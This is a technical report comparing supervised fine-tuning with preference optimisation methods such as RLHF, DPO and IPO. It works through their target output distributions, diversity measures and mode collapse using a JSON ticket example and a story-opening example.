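# Supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation compared: effects on format, variety and generalisation

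## Demonstrations, comparisons and how each becomes a training signal

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and preference optimisation are two ways of adapting a language model after pretraining, the initial phase in which the model learns to predict ordinary text. SFT trains the model to imitate example outputs, while preference optimisation uses judgements about which of two outputs is better. Developers usually apply both to the same model, one after the other, so it is hard to tell which one caused a given behaviour, such as reliably formatting data or opening every story the same way.

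A language model takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token, where a token is a word or a piece of one. To generate text, a program draws a token from those probabilities, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the output, and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the output before token $t$. An output of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 has probability 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36. For an output of several hundred tokens the product is very small, so researchers take its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. This sum, the log-likelihood, is about −1.02 in the example. A value nearer zero means a more probable output.

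The probabilities of all possible outputs to a prompt sum to one, so making some outputs more likely makes others less likely. A base model, which has been pretrained but not fine-tuned, spreads probability over plausible continuations of a document. Given a customer's complaint, it may well continue with a second complaint. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions.

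### Two prompts and their training records

Two tasks serve as examples throughout. The first is to turn a support ticket into JSON, a plain-text format for named fields, using a fixed schema. A schema is a machine-checkable description of the fields, types and structure an output must have. This one requires exactly three fields: `category` (billing, delivery or technical), `order_id` (an integer) and `refund_requested` (true or false). The second task is to write the opening of a short story.

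| | Support ticket | Story opening |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Convert to JSON under the schema: "You charged me twice for order 4471. I want one payment back." | Write the opening of a short story about a man who returns a library book forty years late. |
| Demonstration, or chosen output | `{"category": "billing", "order_id": 4471, "refund_requested": true}` | The book was due on 9 March, and Leonard had by now read it eleven times. |
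| Rejected output | `{"category": "billing", "order_id": "4471", "refund_requested": true}` | Once there was a man named Leonard who forgot to return a library book. |

An SFT record contains a prompt and a demonstration, which is an example output written by a person or another model. A preference pair contains a prompt and two outputs, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, call the two formats prompt–demonstration pairs and preference triplets. The table uses the same text as the demonstration and the chosen output, so the preference record adds only the rejected output. In real studies, the two datasets often also differ in their prompts and authors, so a comparison of the methods is partly a comparison of the data.

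The two outputs in the ticket example differ only in the quotation marks around 4471, which turn an integer into a string and would make a program checking the schema reject the output. The rejected story opening has no such error. Somebody liked it less, and another reader might choose it. Because the ticket has more or less one right answer and the story has many, a method that concentrates probability can help with the ticket and hurt the story.

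### Imitating demonstrations

SFT minimises the negative log-likelihood of the demonstration $y^*$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})$$

At each position, training adjusts the model's parameters, $\theta$, to raise the probability that the model gives to the demonstrated token. A token with probability 0.99 adds only about 0.01 to the loss, while one with probability 0.05 adds about 3.0.

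The loss depends only on how improbable the demonstrated token was. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) lists three consequences. An invented fact and an unusual synonym can receive the same penalty. Bad demonstrations influence the model as much as good ones. And during training the model always continues from the demonstrator's text, whereas in use it continues from its own, including any mistakes. In the ticket example, most of the tokens are field names and punctuation, and a handful carry the content. This may be fine for a schema, since the punctuation has to be right too. In the story, the loss penalises the model for assigning probability to "April" where the demonstrator happened to write "March".

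Some direct evidence shows that this loss does not always track the quality of the output. When Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, on demonstrations, the loss on held-out examples indicated overfitting after one pass through the data. They still trained for 16 passes because human ratings kept improving.

### Turning comparisons into a score

Imitation also works poorly when good behaviour is rare in the data. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a coding assistant. It should recognise common programming mistakes to correct them, but its own code should resemble the best code in its training data, which may be only a small part of that data. A comparison shows directly which code is better. Comparisons are also often easier to collect than demonstrations, since people can recognise a good answer that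 they could not have written.

To train on comparisons, researchers need a rule that connects them to a number. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that every output has a reward $r(x, y)$, and that the chance of a judge preferring one output to another depends only on the difference:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

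Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compare this with Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

A reward model is a language model that has a single number as its output in place of token probabilities. To train one, developers usually start from the SFT model, replace its last layer, and minimise

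$$\mathcal{L}_{R} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

averaged over the preference pairs, with $y_w$ for the chosen output and $y_l$ for the rejected one. Ouyang and colleagues collected their pairs in bulk by asking each labeller to rank between four and nine outputs to a prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs from one sitting.

One limit of this set-up is that a reward has no absolute meaning. Only differences count, so adding 5 to the reward of every output to a prompt changes nothing. If both JSON outputs in a pair break the schema, the record still marks one of them as chosen. The formula also cannot represent a split in taste. If half the judges prefer one story opening and half prefer the other, the fitted rewards come out equal, as they would if no judge had a preference. Such splits are common enough to worry about. Labellers in the work of Ouyang and colleagues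 agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Their reward models predicted the choices of labellers from the training data with 72% accuracy, and those of other labellers with 70%.

### Optimising against the score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model as a stand-in for the judge. The model being trained writes an output, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, classically proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring outputs become more probable. The objective has two parts:

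$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The expectation is the average reward over outputs that the model itself produces. Researchers call such outputs on-policy data, as opposed to a fixed set collected beforehand. The second part is a penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the starting model, which is usually the SFT model. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

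$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Suppose training has made one story opening 20 times as probable as it was under the reference model. The logarithm of 20 is about 3. With β at 0.1, that opening carries a penalty of 0.3, which a modest gain in reward would offset. With β at 1, the penalty is 3. A small β therefore allows large changes. The divergence is averaged over the trained model's outputs, not the reference model's, so an output that the trained model has stopped writing adds nothing to the penalty.

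Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages mode collapse, the concentration of probability on one or a few kinds of output. It also keeps the model's output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, where its scores are most trustworthy. Without such a restraint, training risks over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure declines.

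Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, aims at the same objective without a separate reward model. For each preference pair, it divides the chosen output's probability under the model being trained by its probability under the reference model, does the same for the rejected output, and raises the first ratio relative to the second. It gives more weight to pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate. In practice DPO looks much like SFT, because it uses a fixed dataset and a simple loss and generates no text during training. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as preference alignment in a "supervised learning-like fashion".

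Unlike SFT, DPO trains on a rejected output as well as a preferred one. It usually differs from RLHF in the source of its text. Rafailov and colleagues would ideally draw both outputs of each pair from the reference model, but they note that practitioners would like to reuse public datasets, whose outputs may come from quite different models.

### When a program gives the reward

Reinforcement learning can work without preference data. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) kept the RLHF objective, including its KL penalty, but replaced the reward model with a program that checks the answer. An output that passes receives a fixed reward (they used 10), and any other output receives zero. They called this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and applied it to mathematics problems and to instructions with checkable constraints.

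The ticket task suits this treatment well because a program can check every output, and no such program exists for the story. A schema validator alone would give full marks to well-formed JSON with the wrong category, so a careful developer would also compare the values with a known answer.

Many studies that compare SFT with "RL" use a checker of this kind, which makes the distinction easy to miss. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) is a prominent example. It uses two tasks, a card game in which the model must combine four numbers to reach 24 and finding a route through city streets. In both, a verifier scores each attempt, and its comments go back into the prompt so that the model can try again. The experiment uses no preference pairs, so its results apply to training against a reliable checker and may or may not carry over to training on human taste. In this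 report, preference optimisation means only training on judgements of which output is better, whether through a reward model or directly on pairs.

### How the stages came to follow one another

Learning from comparisons came to language models from robotics and video games. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues had people watch pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and pick the better one. With about an hour of this feedback, they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which had no ready-made reward function. Stiennon and colleagues applied the idea to summaries of Reddit posts in 2020. Judges preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for an SFT model about ten times its size. Among the 6.7-billion-parameter models, longer summaries explained about a third of the advantage of human feedback over SFT. In 2022 Ouyang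 and colleagues extended the method to instructions in general, using about 13,000 prompts for SFT, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Labellers preferred the smallest version of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times larger. DPO followed in 2023, and *Tülu 3* added a stage with verifiable rewards in 2024.

Stiennon et al. and Ouyang et al. both started preference training from an SFT model. When they report that RLHF beats SFT, they are comparing SFT alone with SFT followed by a further stage that used new human judgements.

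Olmo 3, a family of models that the Allen Institute for AI released in late 2025, shows how developers now chain the stages. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, published the data and the intermediate models along with the final ones, which few developers do. The 7-billion-parameter "Think" version, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, went through these steps:

| Stage | Amount of data | Source of the signal |
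|---|---|---|
| SFT | 2.27 million examples | Reasoning and answers, mostly from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 |
| DPO | 200,000 pairs | An output of Qwen 3 32B as chosen, one of the much weaker Qwen 3 0.6B as rejected |
| Reinforcement learning | About 105,000 prompts | Checking programs for mathematics, code and instruction constraints; a language model as judge for chat |

In the DPO stage, the developers assumed that the larger model's output was better and labelled the pairs accordingly, without collecting any preferences. The last stage mixes verifiable rewards with a judge's scores, so it belongs to both of the categories distinguished above. It also drops the KL penalty, which is equivalent to setting β to zero. Ettinger and colleagues call this common practice and report that it did not destabilise training.

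Ettinger and colleagues came close to a direct comparison of SFT and DPO. They took a single SFT model and trained it further in two ways on the same outputs from a 32B model. More SFT on those outputs lowered its average score over ten benchmarks from 70.3 to 64.5. DPO, with the same outputs as chosen and the weak model's outputs as rejected, raised it to 72.9. The starting model and the good examples were the same, so the gain must come from the contrast with the rejected outputs or from how DPO uses that contrast. The researchers suspect that SFT lowered the score because the chosen outputs were worse than those the model had already imitated. A base model that had seen no demonstrations might well respond differently.

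The stages also seem to have different effects. In a separate set of runs, SFT alone averaged 70.1, SFT with DPO 72.7, SFT with reinforcement learning 71.9, and all three 74.1. These are single runs, so the smaller gaps call for some caution. On IFEval, a benchmark of checkable instructions such as length limits, the released 7B model scored 77.9 after SFT, 75.9 after DPO and 88.2 after reinforcement learning, which had rewarded following this kind of instruction.

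*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes the same order for the predecessor model, but developers can depart from this convention. Ettinger and colleagues also trained an "RL-Zero" line that goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, without demonstrations or pairs, which makes it useful as a control.

### Measuring variety and quality

Output variety is how much a model's outputs differ from one another in wording or meaning. Most studies measure it by sampling many outputs from one prompt.

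The oldest measure counts distinct n-grams (runs of n consecutive words). *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) defines it as the number of distinct n-grams divided by the total number. "The train left and the train came back" contains seven two-word runs, six of them distinct, so it scores 0.86. Long texts repeat common words whatever their content, which lowers the ratio. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) therefore uses expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD), which divides by the number of distinct n-grams expected from random draws.

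Embedding distance measures differences in meaning. A separate model turns each output into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The distance is one minus the average similarity over all pairs of outputs. Three story openings with pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 score 0.2. The two measures can give different results. For example, "He missed the last train" and "The final service left without him" share no two-word sequence but tell the same story.

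Friedman and Dieng's Vendi Score expresses variety as an effective number of different outputs. It starts from a table of similarities $K$ between all $n$ outputs, takes the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $K/n$, and computes the exponential of their entropy:

$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

Sixteen identical openings have a Vendi Score of 1, sixteen with nothing in common score 16, and four groups of four identical openings score 4. The score depends on the similarity measure, so a score based on embeddings misses whatever the embeddings miss.

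All three numbers also depend on the sampling temperature, which sharpens or flattens the token probabilities when the model writes. Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 outputs per prompt in both their domain-shift study and their study of diversity collapse, but they used a temperature of 1.0 in the first and 0.6 in the second. The lower temperature favours the most likely tokens more strongly, so scores from the two studies are not directly comparable.

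For tasks with a checkable answer, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. If a model produces valid JSON for a ticket 30% of the time, its pass@1 is 0.30 and its pass@4 is 0.76. Unlike plain accuracy, pass@k is sensitive to variety. Suppose one model has a 50% chance of getting each ticket right, while another always gets the same half of the tickets right and the rest wrong. Both have a pass@1 of 0.5, but the first model's pass@4 is 0.94 and the second's is still 0.5.

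Win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers a model's output to a baseline. The baseline varies between studies. Stiennon and colleagues used human-written summaries, while Ouyang and colleagues used the outputs of their largest SFT model. The judge is now often another language model. Karouzos and colleagues found that the judge model in their domain-shift study agreed with human annotators 62–80% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 69–77% of the time. Each comparison covers only one of the model's outputs, so a model that gave Leonard the same good opening on every request could score very well.

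## Theory: the output distribution each objective aims at

The optimum of a training objective is the distribution over outputs that a model would reach with unlimited data, perfect optimisation and enough flexibility to represent any distribution. Real training can miss this optimum, sometimes badly, but working it out shows which effects come from the objective and which must come from the data or the training process.

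### Supervised fine-tuning copies proportions

Write $p(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a randomly chosen demonstrator answers prompt $x$ with output $y$. The average SFT loss over demonstrators is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}\big(p \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big)$$

The first term, $H(p)$, is the entropy of the demonstrators' distribution, which measures how varied their outputs are. Training cannot change it, so lowering the loss means lowering the KL divergence, which reaches zero only when the model's distribution equals $p$.

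This divergence averages over the demonstrators' outputs, so it runs in the opposite direction from the penalty in RLHF. Researchers call $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$ the forward KL and $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, p)$ the reverse KL. The forward KL is infinite if the model gives zero probability to anything that demonstrators write, so the ideal SFT model must cover rare answers as well as common ones.

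The distribution that SFT aims at includes the mistakes in the demonstrations. If 3% of the ticket demonstrations put quotation marks around the order number, the ideal model does the same on 3% of tickets. Rafailov and colleagues object that a language model should know about a misconception that half of all people hold, but should not state it in half of its answers. Developers can avoid this by changing what the model imitates. Some methods sample many outputs, keep the high-scoring ones and run SFT on those. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) points out that the filter then defines a new target distribution, and SFT fits the model to it.

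### The optimum of RLHF

RLHF also has a target distribution, though the objective does not display it openly. For a single prompt (leaving out $x$), the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

Since $r(y) = \beta \log \exp(r(y)/\beta)$, the reward can move inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp(r(y)/\beta)}\right]$$

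The denominator is almost a probability distribution, except that it does not sum to one. Dividing it by its sum, $Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp(r(y)/\beta)$, fixes that and gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad J(\pi) = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big) + \beta \log Z$$

$Z$ does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is never negative, so $J$ is highest when $\pi = \pi^*$. $\pi^*$ is the reference model's distribution with each output's probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

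For any two outputs $Z$ drops out, which leaves a formula that does most of the work in what follows:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} \exp\left(\frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

Suppose the reference model writes the order number correctly, as an integer, on 70% of tickets and as a string on the other 30%. The reward model scores the correct version 1 point higher, and β is 0.25. This multiplies the odds of the correct version by $e^{1/0.25} = e^4$, or about 55, raising them from 7:3 to about 127:1. The correct version then appears 99.2% of the time, whereas SFT on the same 70/30 mixture would have kept it at 70%.

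### From the optimum to the DPO loss

$Z$ is a sum over every possible output, so nobody can compute it for a real language model. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to avoid it. They took the logarithm of the optimum and solved for the reward:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels. Writing $h^*(y)$ for the log-ratio $\log(\pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$ leaves

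$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(\beta\,[h^*(y_w) - h^*(y_l)]\big)$$

This expresses the raters' choices in terms of the ideal model, with no reward left in it. Putting the model being trained in place of $\pi^*$ and taking the negative log-likelihood of the recorded choices gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)]\big)\Big]$$

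Here $h_\theta(y)$ is the same log-ratio with $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, and $\beta h_\theta$ now acts as the reward. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, any reward function can be put in this form by adding a constant for each prompt, which leaves the optimum unchanged.

If the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters correctly, RLHF and DPO have the same ideal result. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) proves this as a special case of a wider family of objectives. When the two methods produce different models from the same preferences, the difference comes from finite data, the fit of the reward model or the course of training.

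### Two story openings

Suppose the prompt about Leonard's library book has only two possible openings, A and B. When people are asked to write an opening, 60% write A, and when people compare the two, 60% prefer A. These percentages need not agree, since someone who would have written B may like A better on seeing it, but making them equal makes the methods easier to compare.

SFT aims at 60% A and 40% B. For preference optimisation, the Bradley–Terry model turns the raters' split into a reward difference of $\log(0.6/0.4)$, about 0.41. If the reference model writes both openings equally often, the ideal odds of A to B are

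$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

At β = 1 the odds of A are 1.5 to 1, the same 60/40 split as SFT. At β = 0.5 they are 2.25 to 1, or 69% A. At β = 0.1 they are about 58 to 1, or 98.3% A. The model then almost always produces A, although only a small majority of raters preferred it, the reward model made no error and the optimiser reached the exact optimum of the objective.

The reference is usually an SFT model rather than one that gives both answers equal probability. If it already writes A 60% of the time, the majority for A affects the result through both the reference and the preference data. The odds of A become 2.25 to 1 at β = 1 and about 86 to 1 at β = 0.1.

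Concentrating on A is the better policy for a user who wants one opening. A randomly chosen rater gets their preferred opening 60% of the time if the model always writes A, but only 52% of the time if it samples 60/40. The same policy is poor for a user who asks ten times in search of ideas. If the model writes A 98.3% of the time, the probability that all ten openings are A is 84%, compared with 0.6% for the SFT target.

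If raters instead split evenly between A and B, the rewards are equal, the exponential factor is 1, and the optimum keeps the reference model's ratio. If the SFT model wrote A 15 times as often as B, the optimal model does too. Lowering β usually lets the model move further from the reference, but it doesn't change this ratio. GX-Chen and colleagues stress that verifiable rewards routinely produce such ties, because every correct answer gets the same score. An unusual correct answer becomes more likely relative to wrong answers, but not relative to the familiar correct one. On the ticket task, a validator that accepts the three fields in any order would leave the SFT model's usual order in place. This is harmless for JSON, but not for mathematics problems where the less common method is the interesting one.

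### What a bare ordering leaves out

A preference pair records which output won but not by how much, so losing because of a broken schema is recorded the same way as losing because of a slightly duller story opening. The size of the difference can appear only in how often raters agree, as in the 60/40 example. However, datasets often have only one label per pair, so the observed split is always 100 to 0.

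Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that if the data always prefer one output to another, the optimal model never writes the rejected one, however strong the pull towards the reference is meant to be. The Bradley–Terry model assigns a 100% preference only when the reward difference is infinite, and an infinite difference divided by any β is still infinite. Small samples make this problem common. If 80% of people prefer one output, three raters will all choose it about half the time, and the preference will look unanimous.

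On this account, RLHF is partly protected by accident, because a reward model trained with the usual regularisation underfits the labels. It never reaches the infinite values that would fit them perfectly, and this keeps the final model closer to the reference. DPO trains no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection. For a pair with one label, its loss keeps falling, ever more slowly, as the chosen output's lead grows, so no finite lead minimises it. Developers can stop training early, but then how far the model moves depends on the stopping time as well as β.

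Their remedy is identity preference optimisation (IPO). It replaces the unbounded reward with the probability of beating a comparison output, which cannot exceed 1, and keeps a KL penalty of strength τ. With $h_\theta$ standing for the same log-ratio as in the DPO loss, the loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \Big(h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l) - \frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2$$

With τ = 0.1, each label pulls the log-odds of the preferred response towards exactly 5 above the reference, and the loss penalises overshooting as much as falling short. If every rater chooses A, its log-odds settle at 5 above the reference, which means odds of 148 to 1 if the reference odds were even. If 60% choose A, then 60% of the records pull towards +5 and 40% towards −5. Squared error is smallest at their average, +1, so the odds are 2.7 to 1 and A appears 73% of the time. *Human Alignment of Large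 Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) likewise credits the squared term with holding the ratios near the reference, which DPO's loss does not do. The limit is finite but can still be extreme. At τ = 0.01, the same 60/40 split gives odds of about 22,000 to 1.

IPO has drawn two objections. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that its fixed margin may be too small to correct the reference model. If the reference model makes the rejected output more than 148 times as probable as the chosen one, a perfect fit at τ = 0.1 still leaves the rejected output ahead. Long outputs can easily differ by that much, since their log-probabilities are sums over hundreds of tokens. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that the loss controls only the ratio between the two outputs' probabilities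 in a pair. Both outputs could become a hundred times less probable without changing the loss, and the lost probability could go to a third output that no rater has seen. The same is true of DPO's loss. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that IPO's optimum is unique, but their proof assumes comparisons among all the outputs the reference model can produce, which is far more than two per prompt.

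*SP^2DPO* (2026) proposes supplying the missing information about preference strength through a separate β for each pair, based on the meaning and reliability of the preference. A pair in which one response breaks the schema would then get a small β, and a pair of story openings whose ranking is debatable would get a large one. This should help balance the pairs against each other, but it does not by itself solve the problem of having a single label per pair, because DPO's loss for a pair labelled only once has no finite minimum at any positive β.

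### Matching the raters' split

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) object to the optimum on different grounds in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. They argue that even with a perfect reward model, RLHF misrepresents the people whose preferences it learned. Without any penalty, if raters split 51/49, the ideal model would give the majority's answer every time. With the usual penalty, the result depends on β and on a reference model that nobody has checked for fairness. In the example above, where 60% of raters prefer A, a reference model that produces A only 20% of the time leads to a trained model that produces it 27% of the time at β = 1.

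They call a model preference-matching if its probabilities follow the rewards directly:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x, y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{r(x, y')}}$$

For the two openings this gives 60/40. Xiao and colleagues prove that the only penalty with this distribution as its optimum, apart from terms that do not affect the result, is an entropy bonus, $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$, with a weight of 1. This is the same as a KL penalty with β = 1 and a reference that gives every output equal probability, which is why the even reference at β = 1 reproduced the raters' split. They also show that replacing the KL divergence with another from the same general family does not remove the bias.

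The proposal has a problem because almost all possible strings are gibberish. If a good opening is preferred to any given gibberish string 99.9% of the time, it gets about 1,000 times that string's weight, but a million such strings together get about 1,000 times the weight of the opening. Something like this seems to have happened when Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B, a small open model, with the pure entropy bonus. The model's text did not read like human writing, and its perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is per token, was 2,344, against about 7 for ordinary RLHF. The gap was much smaller on the larger Llama-2-7B, at 7.15 against 5.48.

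They therefore restricted the bonus to outputs that resemble natural language and heavily penalised the rest. With this change, the divergence between the trained model and the reward model's preferences was 1.57 for Llama-2-7B (2.23 under ordinary RLHF) and 0.68 for OPT-1.3B (1.16 under ordinary RLHF). This is good evidence that the method moves a model towards its stated target, but weaker evidence that it moves a model towards people's preferences, because the divergence was measured against the reward model's distribution and not a new survey.

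Rafailov and colleagues disagree with matching rater preferences, since they do not want a model to repeat a misconception in proportion to its popularity. Xiao and colleagues partly agree, asking for matching only where no single answer is correct. On the ticket task, if a tenth of raters carelessly preferred the quoted order number, a matching model would break the schema a tenth of the time. The case for matching is stronger for story openings, but even there it is not obvious that an opening preferred by 40% of raters in a comparison should make up 40% of the output.

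### Does the direction of the penalty matter?

A common explanation for lost variety is that the RLHF objective uses the reverse KL. The textbook example fits a single bell curve to a target with two peaks. Minimising the reverse KL puts the curve on one peak, while minimising the forward KL stretches it across both. This is why the reverse KL is called "mode-seeking" and the forward KL "mass-covering", and why some suggest that a forward-KL penalty would preserve variety.

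GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the picture misleads in this setting. The bell curve misses a peak because it is too simple to have two. A flexible model can fit both peaks under either divergence, so what matters is whether the target has two peaks to begin with. Changing the penalty to $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$ changes the target, to

$$\pi^*_{\text{fwd}}(y) = \frac{\beta\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)}$$

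where $\Lambda$ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. Nor does the penalty turn training into SFT towards some fixed distribution. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that, apart from trivial cases, no such distribution exists. The 60/40 example, worked through with both formulas from an even reference, gives:

| β | Share of A, reverse-KL penalty | Share of A, forward-KL penalty |
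|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51.0% | 51.0% |
| 1 | 60.0% | 59.8% |
| 0.1 | 98.3% | 89.2% |
| 0.01 | over 99.99% | 98.8% |
| 0.001 | over 99.99% | 99.9% |

The direction of the penalty matters at intermediate strengths, where the minority opening fades much more slowly under the forward penalty. But at a strength of 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, both targets consist almost entirely of A. If the rewards are equal, both targets keep the reference ratio.

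When outputs differ in both reward and reference probability, β determines which one the policy favours. In one of their simulations, a familiar output had a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05 under the reference, while a rarer one had 1.0 and −5.95. Under the reverse-KL formula, the two are equally likely at β = 0.25/1.9, or about 0.13. As predicted, the trained policy favoured the familiar output at β = 0.15 and the rarer one at β = 0.10. Both outputs get substantial probability only when β is near 0.13.

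With a KL penalty, the optimum gives some probability to every output the reference model can produce. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses this to prove that the penalty prevents mode collapse, which seems to contradict GX-Chen and colleagues. But they set a stricter condition, that all high-reward outputs should have high probability. With β at 0.001 and a reward difference of 0.1, the odds against the lower-reward of two outputs that are equally likely under the reference model are more than 10<sup>43</sup> to 1, so in practice it will never appear, though it remains possible in principle.

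Their experiments only partly fit the theory. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to answer with a random choice of 1 or 2, and rewarded both answers equally. Across several values of β, all but one of the runs with an ordinary reverse-KL penalty ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. The formula predicts that training will preserve the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s. Unless that ratio was already extreme, these runs collapsed further than their target, so the objective cannot fully explain the collapse.

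GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the rewards. Every output above a quality threshold gets a bonus that offsets its low probability under the reference, so that the optimum gives all good outputs equal probability. With this change, many runs in the number task produced 1 and 2 about equally often. On open-ended chat prompts, the number of distinct kinds of answer rose from 3.88 under a standard algorithm to 4.14 with the reverse penalty and 4.62 with the forward one, but variety in meaning, measured by embeddings, did not improve. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the pressure towards collapse to the reward term, which the KL penalty only opposes. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, which moves the probabilities towards being proportional to reward.

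Against this stands work that changed the divergence and reported more variety. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, extended DPO to a family of divergences, each defined by a function $f$. The log-ratios in the DPO loss become $f'(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, where $f'$ is the derivative of $f$. The unknown constant still cancels if $f'$ is undefined at zero, which guarantees that the optimum rules out no output. Forward KL meets this condition, as does the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric compromise between the two directions. They trained Pythia 2.8B on a public set of dialogue preferences and sampled 25 responses per prompt:

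| Divergence | Accuracy on preferences | Distinct two-word sequences (share of total) |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 67.2% | 0.151 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 66.8% | 0.159 |
| Forward KL | 54.3% | 0.210 |

Forward KL gave the most variety, but its accuracy was close to the 50% expected from chance. The simplest reading is that this model had learned less from the preferences. The same β restrains a model more under some divergences than others, as the 98.3% and 89.2% above illustrate, so part of the effect may come from the strength of the restraint rather than the choice of divergence. A fairer test would tune β separately for each divergence and compare variety at equal accuracy. The Jensen–Shannon result is more encouraging because accuracy barely fell, but the gain in variety was also small.

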